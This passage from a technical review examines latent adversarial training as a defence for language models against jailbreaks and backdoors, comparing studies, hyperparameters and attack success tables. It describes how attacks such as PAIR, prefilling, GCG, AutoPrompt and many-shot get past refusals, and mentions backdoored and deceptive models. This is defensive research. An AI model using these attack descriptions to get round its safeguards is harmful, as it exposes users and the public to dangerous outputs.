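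In theory, the untargeted objective is more ambitious. A model that refuses with high probability throughout the ball is unlikely to give any harmful answer there, however it is worded. But no model meets that objective over a ball of useful size, so training has to prioritize some failures over others.

### Only the prompt is perturbed

Sheshadri and colleagues add the perturbation only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. The adversary and the model train on different completions, so a vector fitted to the seventh token of the harmful answer has no counterpart in the refusal, which has different words and may be shorter. Both completions share the prompt, so the program runs the same perturbed prompt with each completion to calculate the two halves of each loss.

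A perturbation restricted to the prompt still affects the reply, because the model uses the activations of the prompt's tokens when it computes each token of the reply, but it can't set those tokens directly. If the adversary could also perturb the reply's positions, it might force each next token, much like the push on the final layer towards the word "kill" that Jermyn wanted to rule out. The restriction also makes the adversary a little more like a user, who normally controls the prompt and not the reply.

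### Keeping harmless answers as they were

Both losses above concern harmful requests only, so the full objective adds the benign loss, which guards against refusing everything:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}},$$

where the harmless prompts come from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues used two versions of the benign loss.

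The version for Llama-2 is supervised fine-tuning, $-\log P(y)$, where $y$ is the dataset's own answer to a harmless prompt. This keeps the model answering, but it also trains the model to imitate the dataset. The version for Llama-3 compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign, KL}} = \text{KL}\big[P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{current}}\big].$$

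The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, taken over outputs drawn from the first model. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dataset uses the third. If training hasn't changed the model, the fine-tuning loss is still $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$, and its gradient moves the model towards the dataset's choice. The KL loss is zero and becomes positive only if the model's probabilities change. If they become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for instance, the KL loss is 0.09.

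The group hypothesizes that KL works better when the dataset's answers are poor relative to what the model can already do. This would make it more useful for stronger models, and in the group's experiments it did help more capable models keep their abilities. But it also preserves the original model's bad behavior on harmless prompts, including any needless refusals. Because the group's main Llama-2 and Llama-3 runs used different benign losses, differences between their results can't be attributed to the models alone.

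The same construction works with other training losses. For backdoors, the group flipped the labels in a loss based on preferences between answers. For unlearning, the adversary pushes the model towards the text it is supposed to forget.

### Untargeted and targeted LAT on the same model

An appendix to the paper compares the two adversaries on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model Meta released in 2024. Both runs needed the same number of passes through the model, so adding a target doesn't increase the amount of computation.

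Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model with six attacks. The simplest is the harmful request itself. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until a version works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, for example "Sure, here are the steps", and the model continues. AutoPrompt and GCG both search for a string of tokens to add to the request. The many-shot attack, combined here with GCG, puts a long series of invented examples of compliance before the request. For the fine-tuned models, the table gives the means of three training runs. The numbers are percentages, except for MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored here from 0 to 1.

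| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU), correct | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Direct request succeeds | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
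| AutoPrompt succeeds | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot succeeds | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Untargeted LAT barely reduced general performance. Targeted LAT lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, by about two and a half points. The difference in conversation quality was within the variation between runs. Direct requests, AutoPrompt and the many-shot attack almost never succeeded against models trained with either kind of LAT.

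Targeted and untargeted LAT differ most on prefilling attacks. Refusal training alone reduced the attack's success rate from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding the untargeted adversary raised it to 37.5%, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction, while adding the targeted adversary halved the 13.5%. GCG shows the same pattern at lower rates, with untargeted LAT again doing worse than refusal training alone. The paper describes untargeted LAT as comparable or slightly worse on most attacks, which seems generous for PAIR, where it let through three times as many attacks as targeted LAT and did no better than the original model.

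The away term may explain part of the result on prefilling. It trains the model on each token of the harmful answer given the harmful tokens before it, which is the situation a prefilled reply creates. A targeted adversary makes the harmful continuation likely, so the term is large and the model is trained to break off partway through. An untargeted adversary is not optimized to raise that probability, so the update mostly restores the refusal at the start of the reply, which a prefilling attack skips.

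This can't be the full explanation, because plain refusal training has the same away term and no adversary to amplify it, yet it beat untargeted LAT on prefilling by a wide margin. Untargeted LAT also stopped almost all AutoPrompt attacks, even though AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for text that gets the model to start complying. So the pattern isn't simply that targeted attacks need a targeted defence. AutoPrompt may be the weaker search, but Sheshadri and colleagues report the comparison without testing an explanation.

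The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one model and one set of prompts, with one row of results for each adversary. An adversary that only has to break the refusal may work best with a different budget than one that has to produce a particular text, so a different setting might have helped the untargeted version. The gap on prefilling is far larger than the spread between runs and would take quite a lot of tuning to close. The gaps on AutoPrompt and direct requests are too small to mean anything.

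### What the developer has to know

The developer has to supply the target. This is easy for jailbreaks, because anybody can recognise instructions for a bomb and some open models will write them. The developer needs a dataset of such text, which is unpleasant to make and store, but doesn't need to know which jailbreak will produce it.

The target also doesn't have to match the failure exactly. In the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used harmful text from a separate dataset instead of samples of what the backdoored models wrote when triggered. They conclude that LAT can help even when the developer doesn't know the failure precisely. That seems right, but in those experiments the target text and the actual failure were both examples of harmful compliance. Pushing a model towards bomb instructions probably wouldn't trigger a backdoor that made it slip subtle errors into financial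 advice, and a developer who had never thought of financial advice would have no reason to collect other target text.

Casper and colleagues wanted LAT to address failures that developers haven't thought of. The failures of the deceptive models that worried the alignment theorists are even harder to specify. The harmful output might be working code or an ordinary-looking email that is harmful only because of the situation in which the model produces it, so there is no obvious text $\tilde{y}$ to put in the dataset.

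A target therefore makes the adversary better at finding the failure the developer has in mind, but does little to steer it toward any other. This tradeoff suits a company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to make weapons, but for Christiano's original problem it gives up much of what made latent perturbations attractive. Some later methods choose the perturbation without using a fixed harmful text. They don't need a dataset of harmful answers, but the developer still has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

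## Which layers, how large a perturbation, and what keeps training stable?

A developer who has chosen a target still has to decide which layers to perturb, how far, and for how many PGD steps. There is no theory for choosing these values, so researchers find them by trial and error. Like Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT hard to configure, and they reported that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all mattered. A sweep over 36 configurations would cancel out LAT's saving in GPU hours over a single run of R2D2.

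Three 2026 papers give LAT settings used by other groups. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained LAT models as a baseline for their own defence. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used LAT to stop models from repeating private details from the documents they process. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make LAT more efficient for text classifiers, such as spam filters.

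| Work | Model | Perturbed layers | Budget and PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa text classifier, 24 layers | 3 | Several budgets compared |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, 32 layers | 4 | Several budgets compared |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat, 32 layers | 8, 16, 24, 30 | Budget chosen by sweep |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five backdoored chat models | 4, 12, 20, 28 | Budget chosen by sweep |
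| Assogba and colleagues | Four chat models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0, 16 steps |
| Duddu and He | Three chat models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Four, at about 20, 45, 70 and 90% of depth | 2.0, 8 steps |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B classifier | 4 | 1.0, 8 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B classifier | 8 | 1.5, 8 steps |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B classifier | 4 | 0.5, 8 steps |

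### One early layer, or four spread out

Casper's group tried different layers and kept the one with the best combination of ordinary accuracy and robustness. This was a fairly early layer in transformers and one close to the output in their image classifier. The transformer result is slightly surprising, because the argument for LAT is that a network's representations become more abstract with depth. But a perturbation at layer 4 leaves 28 more layers to turn a small change into a coherent change of behaviour, and that may matter more than how abstract the representations are. Choosing the layer this way also slightly favours LAT in the comparison with the embedding-space baseline, which had no layer to choose.

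Sheshadri's group usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. (For one unlearning method, they got better results from perturbing the activations just before the layer that the method trains.) They don't explain why several layers help, but one possibility is that when only one layer is perturbed, the model can learn to undo the perturbation in the next layer without changing how it represents harmful requests in other layers. Perturbing layers at different depths would make that less effective.

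Layer numbers don't transfer between models of different depth. Assogba's group gives one list of layers for all four of its models. The list includes layer 24, which is nearly at the output of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Jermyn feared that an adversary that close to the output could force the next word. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, the same list leaves more than the top two-fifths of the network unperturbed. Duddu and He avoided this problem by placing perturbations at fixed fractions of the depth.

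### Why a budget of 6 may be smaller than a budget of 2

The budgets in the table can't be compared directly, because the effect of a perturbation depends on how long the activation vector already is. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. A perturbation of length 6 at right angles to the activation vector turns it by 31 degrees if the vector has length 10, but by only 3.4 degrees if it has length 100.

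Typical vector lengths differ between models because of how developers built and trained them, and within a model because each layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors usually grow with depth. In the sweep by He's group, for example, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-3B both use 2,048 numbers per token, but the best budget for Qwen, at a different layer, was three times the best budget for Pythia.

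The number of tokens also matters, and its effect depends on whether the budget limits the length of the perturbation across the whole prompt or at each token. With a budget of 6 for the whole prompt, an adversary can give each of 16 tokens a perturbation of length 1.5, but each of 400 tokens only 0.3. If the budget of 6 applies to each token separately, the total length can reach 24 for the short prompt and 120 for the long one. A reported budget therefore means little unless the paper also specifies which kind it used and which tokens the adversary could perturb. In the ordinary LAT runs by He's group, for example, the adversary could perturb only the last 20 tokens.

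Perturbing four layers also lets the adversary build a total perturbation larger than the limit for a single layer. The residual stream carries the perturbation from layer 8 to layer 16, where the next one adds to it. Ignoring how the layers in between respond, four perturbations of length 6 add up to a length of 24 if they all point in the same direction, or 12 if they are all at right angles to each other.

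### Enough steps to reach the edge

The perturbation budget limits the adversary only if the search can reach it. He's group moved the perturbation by one-fifth of the budget at each step of its LAT baseline. Eight such steps in a straight line would cover 1.6 times the budget, so the search can easily reach the limit.

The step size and number of steps can limit the adversary more tightly than the perturbation budget does. Assogba's group used 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a budget of 6.0. If the search starts from zero and each step moves every entry by about the learning rate, as with the widely used Adam optimiser, no entry moves by much more than 0.016 in total. For a token with 4,096 entries, that gives a perturbation of length about 1.0. If the budget applies to each token, the perturbation stays well below it, and raising the budget would have no effect. If the budget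 covers the whole prompt, it starts to matter at about 35 tokens. A different update rule would give different numbers.

More steps also take more computation. He and colleagues estimate that eight steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's total. Making several weight updates for each search spreads this computation over more training. Duddu and He made two updates per search, and Assogba's group made four. But the first update changes the model, so the later ones train against a perturbation that may no longer be the most harmful, or even harmful at all.

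### Balls, boxes and ellipsoids

The plain $L_2$ ball allows equally large perturbations in every direction, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 across ordinary text and another has 0.1. A perturbation budget of 1 lets the adversary move the first by a tenth of a standard deviation or the second by ten standard deviations, to a value the model has probably never computed.

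Clipping to the range of activations in the current batch, as Casper's group did, restricts the perturbation to the part of the ball that lies inside a box. The group describes the limits as the minimum and maximum "across all neurons". If that means one range shared by every neuron, a few neurons with very large activations would set it, and it would barely restrict the others.

Per-neuron normalisation is a more direct remedy. It divides each entry of the perturbation by a measure of how much that neuron usually varies, then limits the length of the result. In the original units, the allowed region becomes an ellipsoid that is wider along neurons whose activations vary more. Casper's group tried both kinds of distance and found no clear difference, so it pooled the results.

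Neurons also vary together, and normalising them one at a time ignores this. If two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, they nearly always rise and fall together, but per-neuron normalisation treats raising both the same as raising one and lowering the other. Whitening distinguishes these changes by using principal component analysis to find uncorrelated directions, then rescaling each direction to have the same variance. In this example, the standard deviation is 1.41 in the direction that raises both activations and 0.1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. A ball in the whitened space therefore lets the adversary move about fourteen times as far in the first direction as in the second.

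Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening while training a model to forget Harry Potter. The model forgot less than with the plain ball, but it also lost less general ability. Perhaps whitening limits the adversary to realistic states, which damage the model less. But weakening the adversary by shrinking the plain ball could produce the same trade-off. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing general ability under the two constraints at equal forgetting.

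### What keeps the weights from drifting

The benign loss also stabilises training, in both its fine-tuning and KL versions. In the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri's group took the harmless data from the "helpful" half of a human-preference dataset. Duddu and He combined fine-tuning and KL, giving the KL term half the weight of the other terms. They also trained the model on the safe answer without perturbation. He's group likewise added the loss on the clean example to the loss under attack. Training on clean examples guards against a model that behaves well when perturbed but badly when not. The pure LAT objective doesn't rule out such a model if the search leaves out the centre of the ball, where the perturbation is zero.

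Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-64 adapters have about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Assogba's group and Duddu and He both used rank 64, which was about 2.1% of the model's parameters in Duddu and He's case. The main benefit is lower memory use. Restricting the update to low rank also leaves less scope to damage unrelated abilities, though a low-rank change can still have a large effect and damage them.

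Some runs fail numerically. Sheshadri and colleagues list handling NaNs as one of the keys to stable training. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation, such as dividing zero by zero. If one gets into the gradients and the program applies the update anyway, it can spread to every weight and make the model unusable in a single step.

The away term in targeted LAT, $-\log(1-p)$, becomes infinite when the harmful token's probability $p$ is exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. A strong adversary produces probabilities this high, so a careless implementation fails when the attack works best. Computing the loss in 32-bit precision helps, as does skipping any batch whose loss isn't finite. A search that divides the gradient by its length, as the LAT baseline of He's group does, must also handle a gradient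 of zero.

Duddu and He also added a cutoff to their away term, which ignores any token whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). Training then stops making tokens less likely once the model is already unlikely to produce them.

These measures don't rescue every combination. Sheshadri's group tried adding LAT to R2D2, found the training unstable and left it for later work.

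### LAT-ReFT: a small correction and a thinner model to attack

He and colleagues reduced the cost of both halves of the loop. For the outer step, they froze the whole model and trained only a correction at one layer, using an existing technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Their version, LAT-ReFT, replaces an activation vector $h$ with

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ picks out $r$ directions in activation space. The formula replaces the part of $h$ along those directions, $Rh$, with learned values, $Wh + b$, and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. With 64 directions and 4,096 activations, $R$, $W$ and $b$ together have about 524,000 parameters, or 0.0066% of the Llama-3.1-8B classifier. LoRA of the same rank adds as many to a single square weight matrix.

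Such a small correction has to be applied to the right tokens and layers. These classifiers read their answer from the last token, but correcting only that token is not enough, because later layers copy the attack's effects into it from earlier tokens. The group proved a lower bound on this leakage and then measured the effect on Pythia-1.4B, using GCG to add adversarial tokens to the end of film reviews. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. Corrections in very late layers also worked badly, probably because the perturbation had by then spread too far for a low-rank correction to undo. Increasing the rank from 4 to 64 reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 94% to 15%.

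For the inner step, the group ran PGD on a thinned copy of the model, called a surrogate, and applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. The surrogate lacked a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. To decide which neurons to keep, the group multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summed the absolute values over a small set of examples. The sum is large for neurons that are both active and able to change the loss.

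The choice of which neurons to remove was critical. On Pythia-1.4B, removing the lowest-scoring quarter cut computation by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, about the same as having no defence. Removing three-quarters of the neurons by score also raised it to 95%.

| Classifier (film reviews) | Computation saved per step | GCG success, no defence | GCG success, full LAT | GCG success, LAT-ReFT |
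|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 97% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 99% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 97% | 14% | 33% |

Estimated computation fell by 29.6% on average. Measured time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia but only 12.7% on Qwen, where fixed overhead such as moving data took up more of the total. The memory savings were larger. Peak use on Qwen fell from 56 to 15 gigabytes, which would let the job run on a much cheaper GPU.

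In all three rows, more attacks succeeded against LAT-ReFT than against full LAT. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time against LAT-ReFT and 6% against full LAT. On two other tasks with Pythia, LAT-ReFT resisted GCG better than full LAT did. Each success rate comes from a pool of only 100 examples. GCG also ran for just ten rounds, so a longer attack might succeed more often against either defence. The group expects the savings to carry over to models that write text, but hasn't tested whether the robustness does.

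### Signs of a bad configuration

An adversary that is too weak is easy to miss because the defence loss starts low and stays low, which looks like successful training even though the perturbations never made the model misbehave. A better check is to generate text with the perturbation in place. If the model still refuses, or a random perturbation of the same size has as much effect, the weight updates have little to correct. The randomly thinned surrogate had this problem, since the full model learns nothing from perturbations that fool only the surrogate. Clean accuracy stayed high in that experiment, so it didn't reveal the problem.

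Even a successful search can find latent perturbations unlike those that real attacks produce. In one of the tasks used by He's group, a classifier judges inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and the attacker adds a ten-token suffix. Full LAT reduced GCG's success rate only from 92% to 88%, while R2D2, which trains on real GCG text, reduced it to 4%. The group suspects that latent perturbations transfer poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt.

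If the adversary is too strong, the loss under perturbation stays high however long training continues, because each new search breaks the model again, as in the two-activation example with a budget of 1.2. The model may then start refusing everything, or its text may deteriorate. The obvious remedies are reducing the budget and moving the last perturbed layer further from the output.

Some failures don't show up in the loss. Casper's group found that some configurations of LAT made a language model more susceptible to its own trojan, which went unexposed during training because the data didn't contain the trigger.

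The remaining check is to measure scores on harmless tasks, using data that was not used in training. Duddu and He report a drop of less than six percentage points for their whole system on two multiple-choice tests, but they also used questions from those tests as harmless training data. Abilities that neither test covers could have declined more.

Assogba's group measured knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as the group's own defence, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, but it preserved markedly less of these abilities. On the other three models, LAT reached higher peak safety. The group describes a single LAT configuration for all four models, so the poor result on Llama may reflect either the method or a budget that didn't suit that model. Users can turn down the group's defence if it does too much harm, but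 changing LAT's budget means retraining, because the budget is built into the weights.

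## How much does it reduce jailbreaks?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct became considerably harder to jailbreak when Sheshadri and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to its refusal training. The success rate of the PAIR attack, for example, fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. But the adversary in that run perturbed the embeddings as well as deeper layers, so we can't tell from these results how much the deeper perturbations contributed.

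### Adding one component at a time

The group's experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat separates the effect of refusal training from that of the adversary. One version of the model had refusal training only. A second had the same training while an adversary perturbed the embeddings, a method taken from Xhonneux and colleagues. In a third, the adversary also perturbed the residual stream at four deeper layers. For comparison, the group trained a version with R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which adds real GCG attacks to refusal training.

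The group trained each version three times with different random seeds, which control chance factors such as the order of the examples. It then ran the same six attacks it used on Llama-3 and averaged the results across the three runs. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged whether each attack succeeded. All figures are percentages except those for MT-Bench and training passes.

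| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding perturbations | Embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU), correct | 46.4 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| Direct request succeeds | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
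| PAIR succeeds | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling succeeds | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| AutoPrompt succeeds | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GCG succeeds | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many-shot succeeds | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training passes, relative to refusal training | – | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Refusal training alone reduced jailbreaks surprisingly little. The average success rate across the six attacks fell from 15.2% to 11.2%, and GCG and AutoPrompt succeeded more often than against the original model. But the three runs differed a lot. The standard error for GCG, which estimates how far an average of three runs might be from the true average, was 10.4 percentage points. So it isn't clear that refusal training made GCG more effective, only that it didn't reliably help.

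Perturbing the embeddings reduced the average to 1.7%, and adding the latent perturbations reduced it to 1.1%. R2D2's average was 2.9%. It did best against AutoPrompt and GCG, which both search for adversarial tokens like those in its training data, and worse against PAIR and prefilling, which work differently. LAT matched R2D2's 0.7% on GCG without training on any GCG text. This is fairly good evidence for the method's basic idea, that training on continuous perturbations can protect a model against discrete attacks it hasn't seen.

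### Seven hundred times fewer passes

R2D2 needed about 729 times as many passes through the model as LAT, but Sheshadri's group found that it took only 36 times as many GPU hours. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs for less than 12 hours, or at most 96 GPU hours, so a LAT run took no more than about 2.7 GPU hours.

Adding latent perturbations doesn't increase the number of passes, presumably because one search can adjust the perturbations at every layer using the same gradients. Training with embedding perturbations alone also takes nine times as many passes as refusal training. Whether latent perturbations are worth adding therefore depends on how they affect the model's robustness and its other abilities.

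### What the deeper perturbations add

By StrongREJECT's scores, latent perturbations add little to embedding perturbations. The full method lowers the average jailbreak success rate by 10.1 percentage points compared with refusal training, and embedding perturbations alone lower it by 9.5 points, about 94% of the improvement.

The remaining differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The full method did better by 0.5 points on PAIR (standard error about 1.3) and by 1.4 points on prefilling (standard error about 2.5). Only the 1.2-point difference on GCG (standard error 0.5) looks like more than chance, and even that is uncertain with three runs of each method.

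The group also scored the same attacks with the grader from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. That grader labels more replies as successful attacks than the first one does.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat | Embedding only, StrongREJECT | With latent, StrongREJECT | Embedding only, HarmBench | With latent, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| PAIR | 3.0% | 2.5% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
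| Prefilling | 4.3% | 2.9% | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 1.9% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Many-shot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The latent perturbations halved the average jailbreak success rate, from 7.2% to 3.6%, as measured by HarmBench's grader. Most of the reduction comes from PAIR, where the success rate fell by 12.7 points, far more than the variation between runs.

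Both graders scored PAIR attacks on the same models, but before the latent perturbations were added, HarmBench's grader classified many replies as harmful that StrongREJECT did not. Adding the perturbations eliminated most of these replies and hardly changed the rate that StrongREJECT classified as harmful. PAIR's rewritten requests can be milder than the originals, so the extra refusals may have mostly replaced vague or half-relevant answers. StrongREJECT may instead have missed real harm, and someone would have to read the replies to find out.

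Adding the deeper perturbations also lowered conversation quality, from 0.622 with embedding perturbations alone to 0.586 with both, a drop about five times its standard error. The MMLU score rose slightly, as did the share of harmless requests answered, though the rise in that share was smaller than its standard error. For Llama-2, the deeper perturbations therefore worsen conversation in exchange for a gain in robustness that depends heavily on the grader.

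This is the group's only jailbreak test that isolates the effect of the latent perturbations. The Llama-3 experiment has no version with embedding perturbations alone. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also compares LAT with embedding-space training, but it mainly examines how the resulting models represent refusal internally. The jailbreak evidence that deeper perturbations work better than shallow ones therefore comes from three runs of each method on one model from 2023.

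### A success rate depends on who is grading

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the choice of grader can matter more than the choice of defence. Each cell in this table gives the StrongREJECT figure first and the HarmBench figure second, in percent.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
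| PAIR | 8.9 / 54.0 | 14.3 / 60.3 | 3.3 / 9.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 / 72.9 | 13.5 / 22.9 | 6.8 / 10.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 / 27.1 | 1.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| GCG | 19.7 / 59.6 | 3.9 / 8.3 | 0.9 / 2.1 |
| Many-shot | 16.5 / 32.3 | 3.3 / 14.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

GCG's success rate against the original model is about 20% with the StrongREJECT grader and 60% with the HarmBench grader. For PAIR, the two rates differ by a factor of six. The largest gap in percentage points is for the many-shot attack on the original Llama-2, which succeeded 20.8% of the time according to one grader and 94.9% according to the other. If one paper reports a 5% attack success rate against its defence and another reports 15%, the difference may come entirely from the graders.

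Neither grader is a reliable standard. StrongREJECT's designers tried to keep it from counting failed attacks as successes, but after reading replies themselves, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported might be false positives. The true rates could therefore be lower than either column shows. The group didn't estimate how often the grader missed real successes, and those misses would make the true rates higher.

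The relative improvement varies much less between graders. Compared with refusal training, the full method reduced PAIR's success rate by 77% according to StrongREJECT and 85% according to HarmBench. The reductions were 50% and 56% for prefilling, and 77% and 75% for GCG. If a grader overstates the success rate by the same factor for both models, these percentages don't change. So the claim that LAT prevents at least half of the attacks that get past refusal training is better supported than any particular success rate.

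Plain refusal training also looks worst against PAIR. Both graders found that it left Llama-3 slightly more vulnerable to the attack than before. PAIR keeps rewording a request, while refusal training teaches the model to refuse one wording of it. Adding perturbations to the model's activations during refusal training worked far better, even though the harmful requests were the same.

An attacker can also try several attacks on the same request. If all six attacks were tested on the same requests, the share broken by at least one attack must lie between the highest individual rate and the sum of all six. For the LAT-trained Llama-3, that range is 6.8% to 11.0% with StrongREJECT and 10.1% to 21.8% with HarmBench. For refusal training, it is 14.3% to 36.0% with StrongREJECT and 60.3% to 100% with HarmBench. LAT therefore does better than refusal training on this measure too, but an attacker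 who tried all six automated attacks would still get answers to a noticeable fraction of harmful requests.

Llama-3 scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU after latent adversarial training than after refusal training. Because MMLU questions have four options, guessing scores 25%, so the drop is about 7% of the model's advantage over guessing. Llama-2's score dropped by 0.2 points, though its training used a different loss on benign data.

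Llama-3 answered almost the same share of harmless requests after latent adversarial training, but this test was easy to pass. GPT-4 wrote the requests in the style of the harmful ones, and a program searched the replies for standard refusal phrases, so a useless answer would count as compliance.

### The jailbreaks people found by hand

The Molotov cocktail jailbreak that Sheshadri's group found by hand works without a strange suffix, invented examples or a prefilled reply. The group put the model online so that others could look for more jailbreaks, and cautioned that the model was a demonstration of one technique, not a product with every available defence.

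This kind of manual testing has no success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts. But it shows that the averages above are limited. They cover only six attacks that the researchers chose, and a low average over those doesn't bound how well a new attack could work. The harmful requests in LAT's training data were also fairly blunt, like the AdvBench requests they imitate. A request that reads like homework may produce activations that the adversary never reached.

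### A test by another group

Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich tested their LAT baseline with mostly different attacks. Their study, first posted in February 2026, covered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The group's own defence, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta compares the features on the words of a harmful request when it appears alone and when it appears inside a jailbreak. Features that shift consistently between the two are probably involved in the jailbreak, so CC-Delta pushes them back while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

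The group collected 808 harmful requests from two existing datasets and held out half for testing. Applying 12 jailbreaks to each held-out request gave 4,848 test prompts. Six jailbreaks put the request inside a template, such as instructions to play an amoral character. The other six rewrite it, for instance by splitting it into pieces or adding an appeal to expert authority. The group chose jailbreaks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one model. PAIR was the thirteenth attack and the only one that Sheshadri's group had also used.

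Assogba's group measured safety as 1 minus the average score from two StrongREJECT graders. They measured usefulness as the average of scores for knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval) and fluency.

LAT made all four models safer, and it reached a higher peak of safety than CC-Delta on all but Llama-3.1-8B, where it also did the most harm to usefulness relative to CC-Delta. These results are encouraging because the jailbreak templates and rewritings are unlike anything in LAT's training data and are much closer to what ordinary users try than GCG's gibberish.

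The comparison didn't treat the two defences equally, so it is hard to say which is better. Assogba and colleagues trained LAT on roughly twice as much data as CC-Delta. AdvBench supplied 520 of the 808 test requests and also seeded the harmful requests in LAT's training set, so LAT may have had an advantage on those topics. CC-Delta had an advantage too, since it trained on the other half of the same collection. The choice of settings favoured CC-Delta, because the group evaluated it at many settings and picked the safest one for each level of lost usefulness, but tested only one LAT configuration for each model.

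The version of LAT that Assogba and colleagues used may also differ from the original. Their stated objective subtracts the loss on the harmful answer directly, so training can keep lowering the total by making that answer ever less likely. Sheshadri's version uses an away term that levels off to prevent this. Assogba's stated objective also has no benign loss, although the group says it followed the original training procedure. If the code matches the formula, either difference could explain some of the damage to Llama-3.1-8B.

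The adversary again perturbed both the embeddings and deeper layers, and the study doesn't include a version that perturbs only the embeddings. Its results therefore support the combined method but don't add to the Llama-2 evidence on what the deeper layers contribute. The main comparison also combines the attacks into one safety score, so it doesn't show which jailbreaks LAT stopped.

### Against circuit breakers, and in longer conversations

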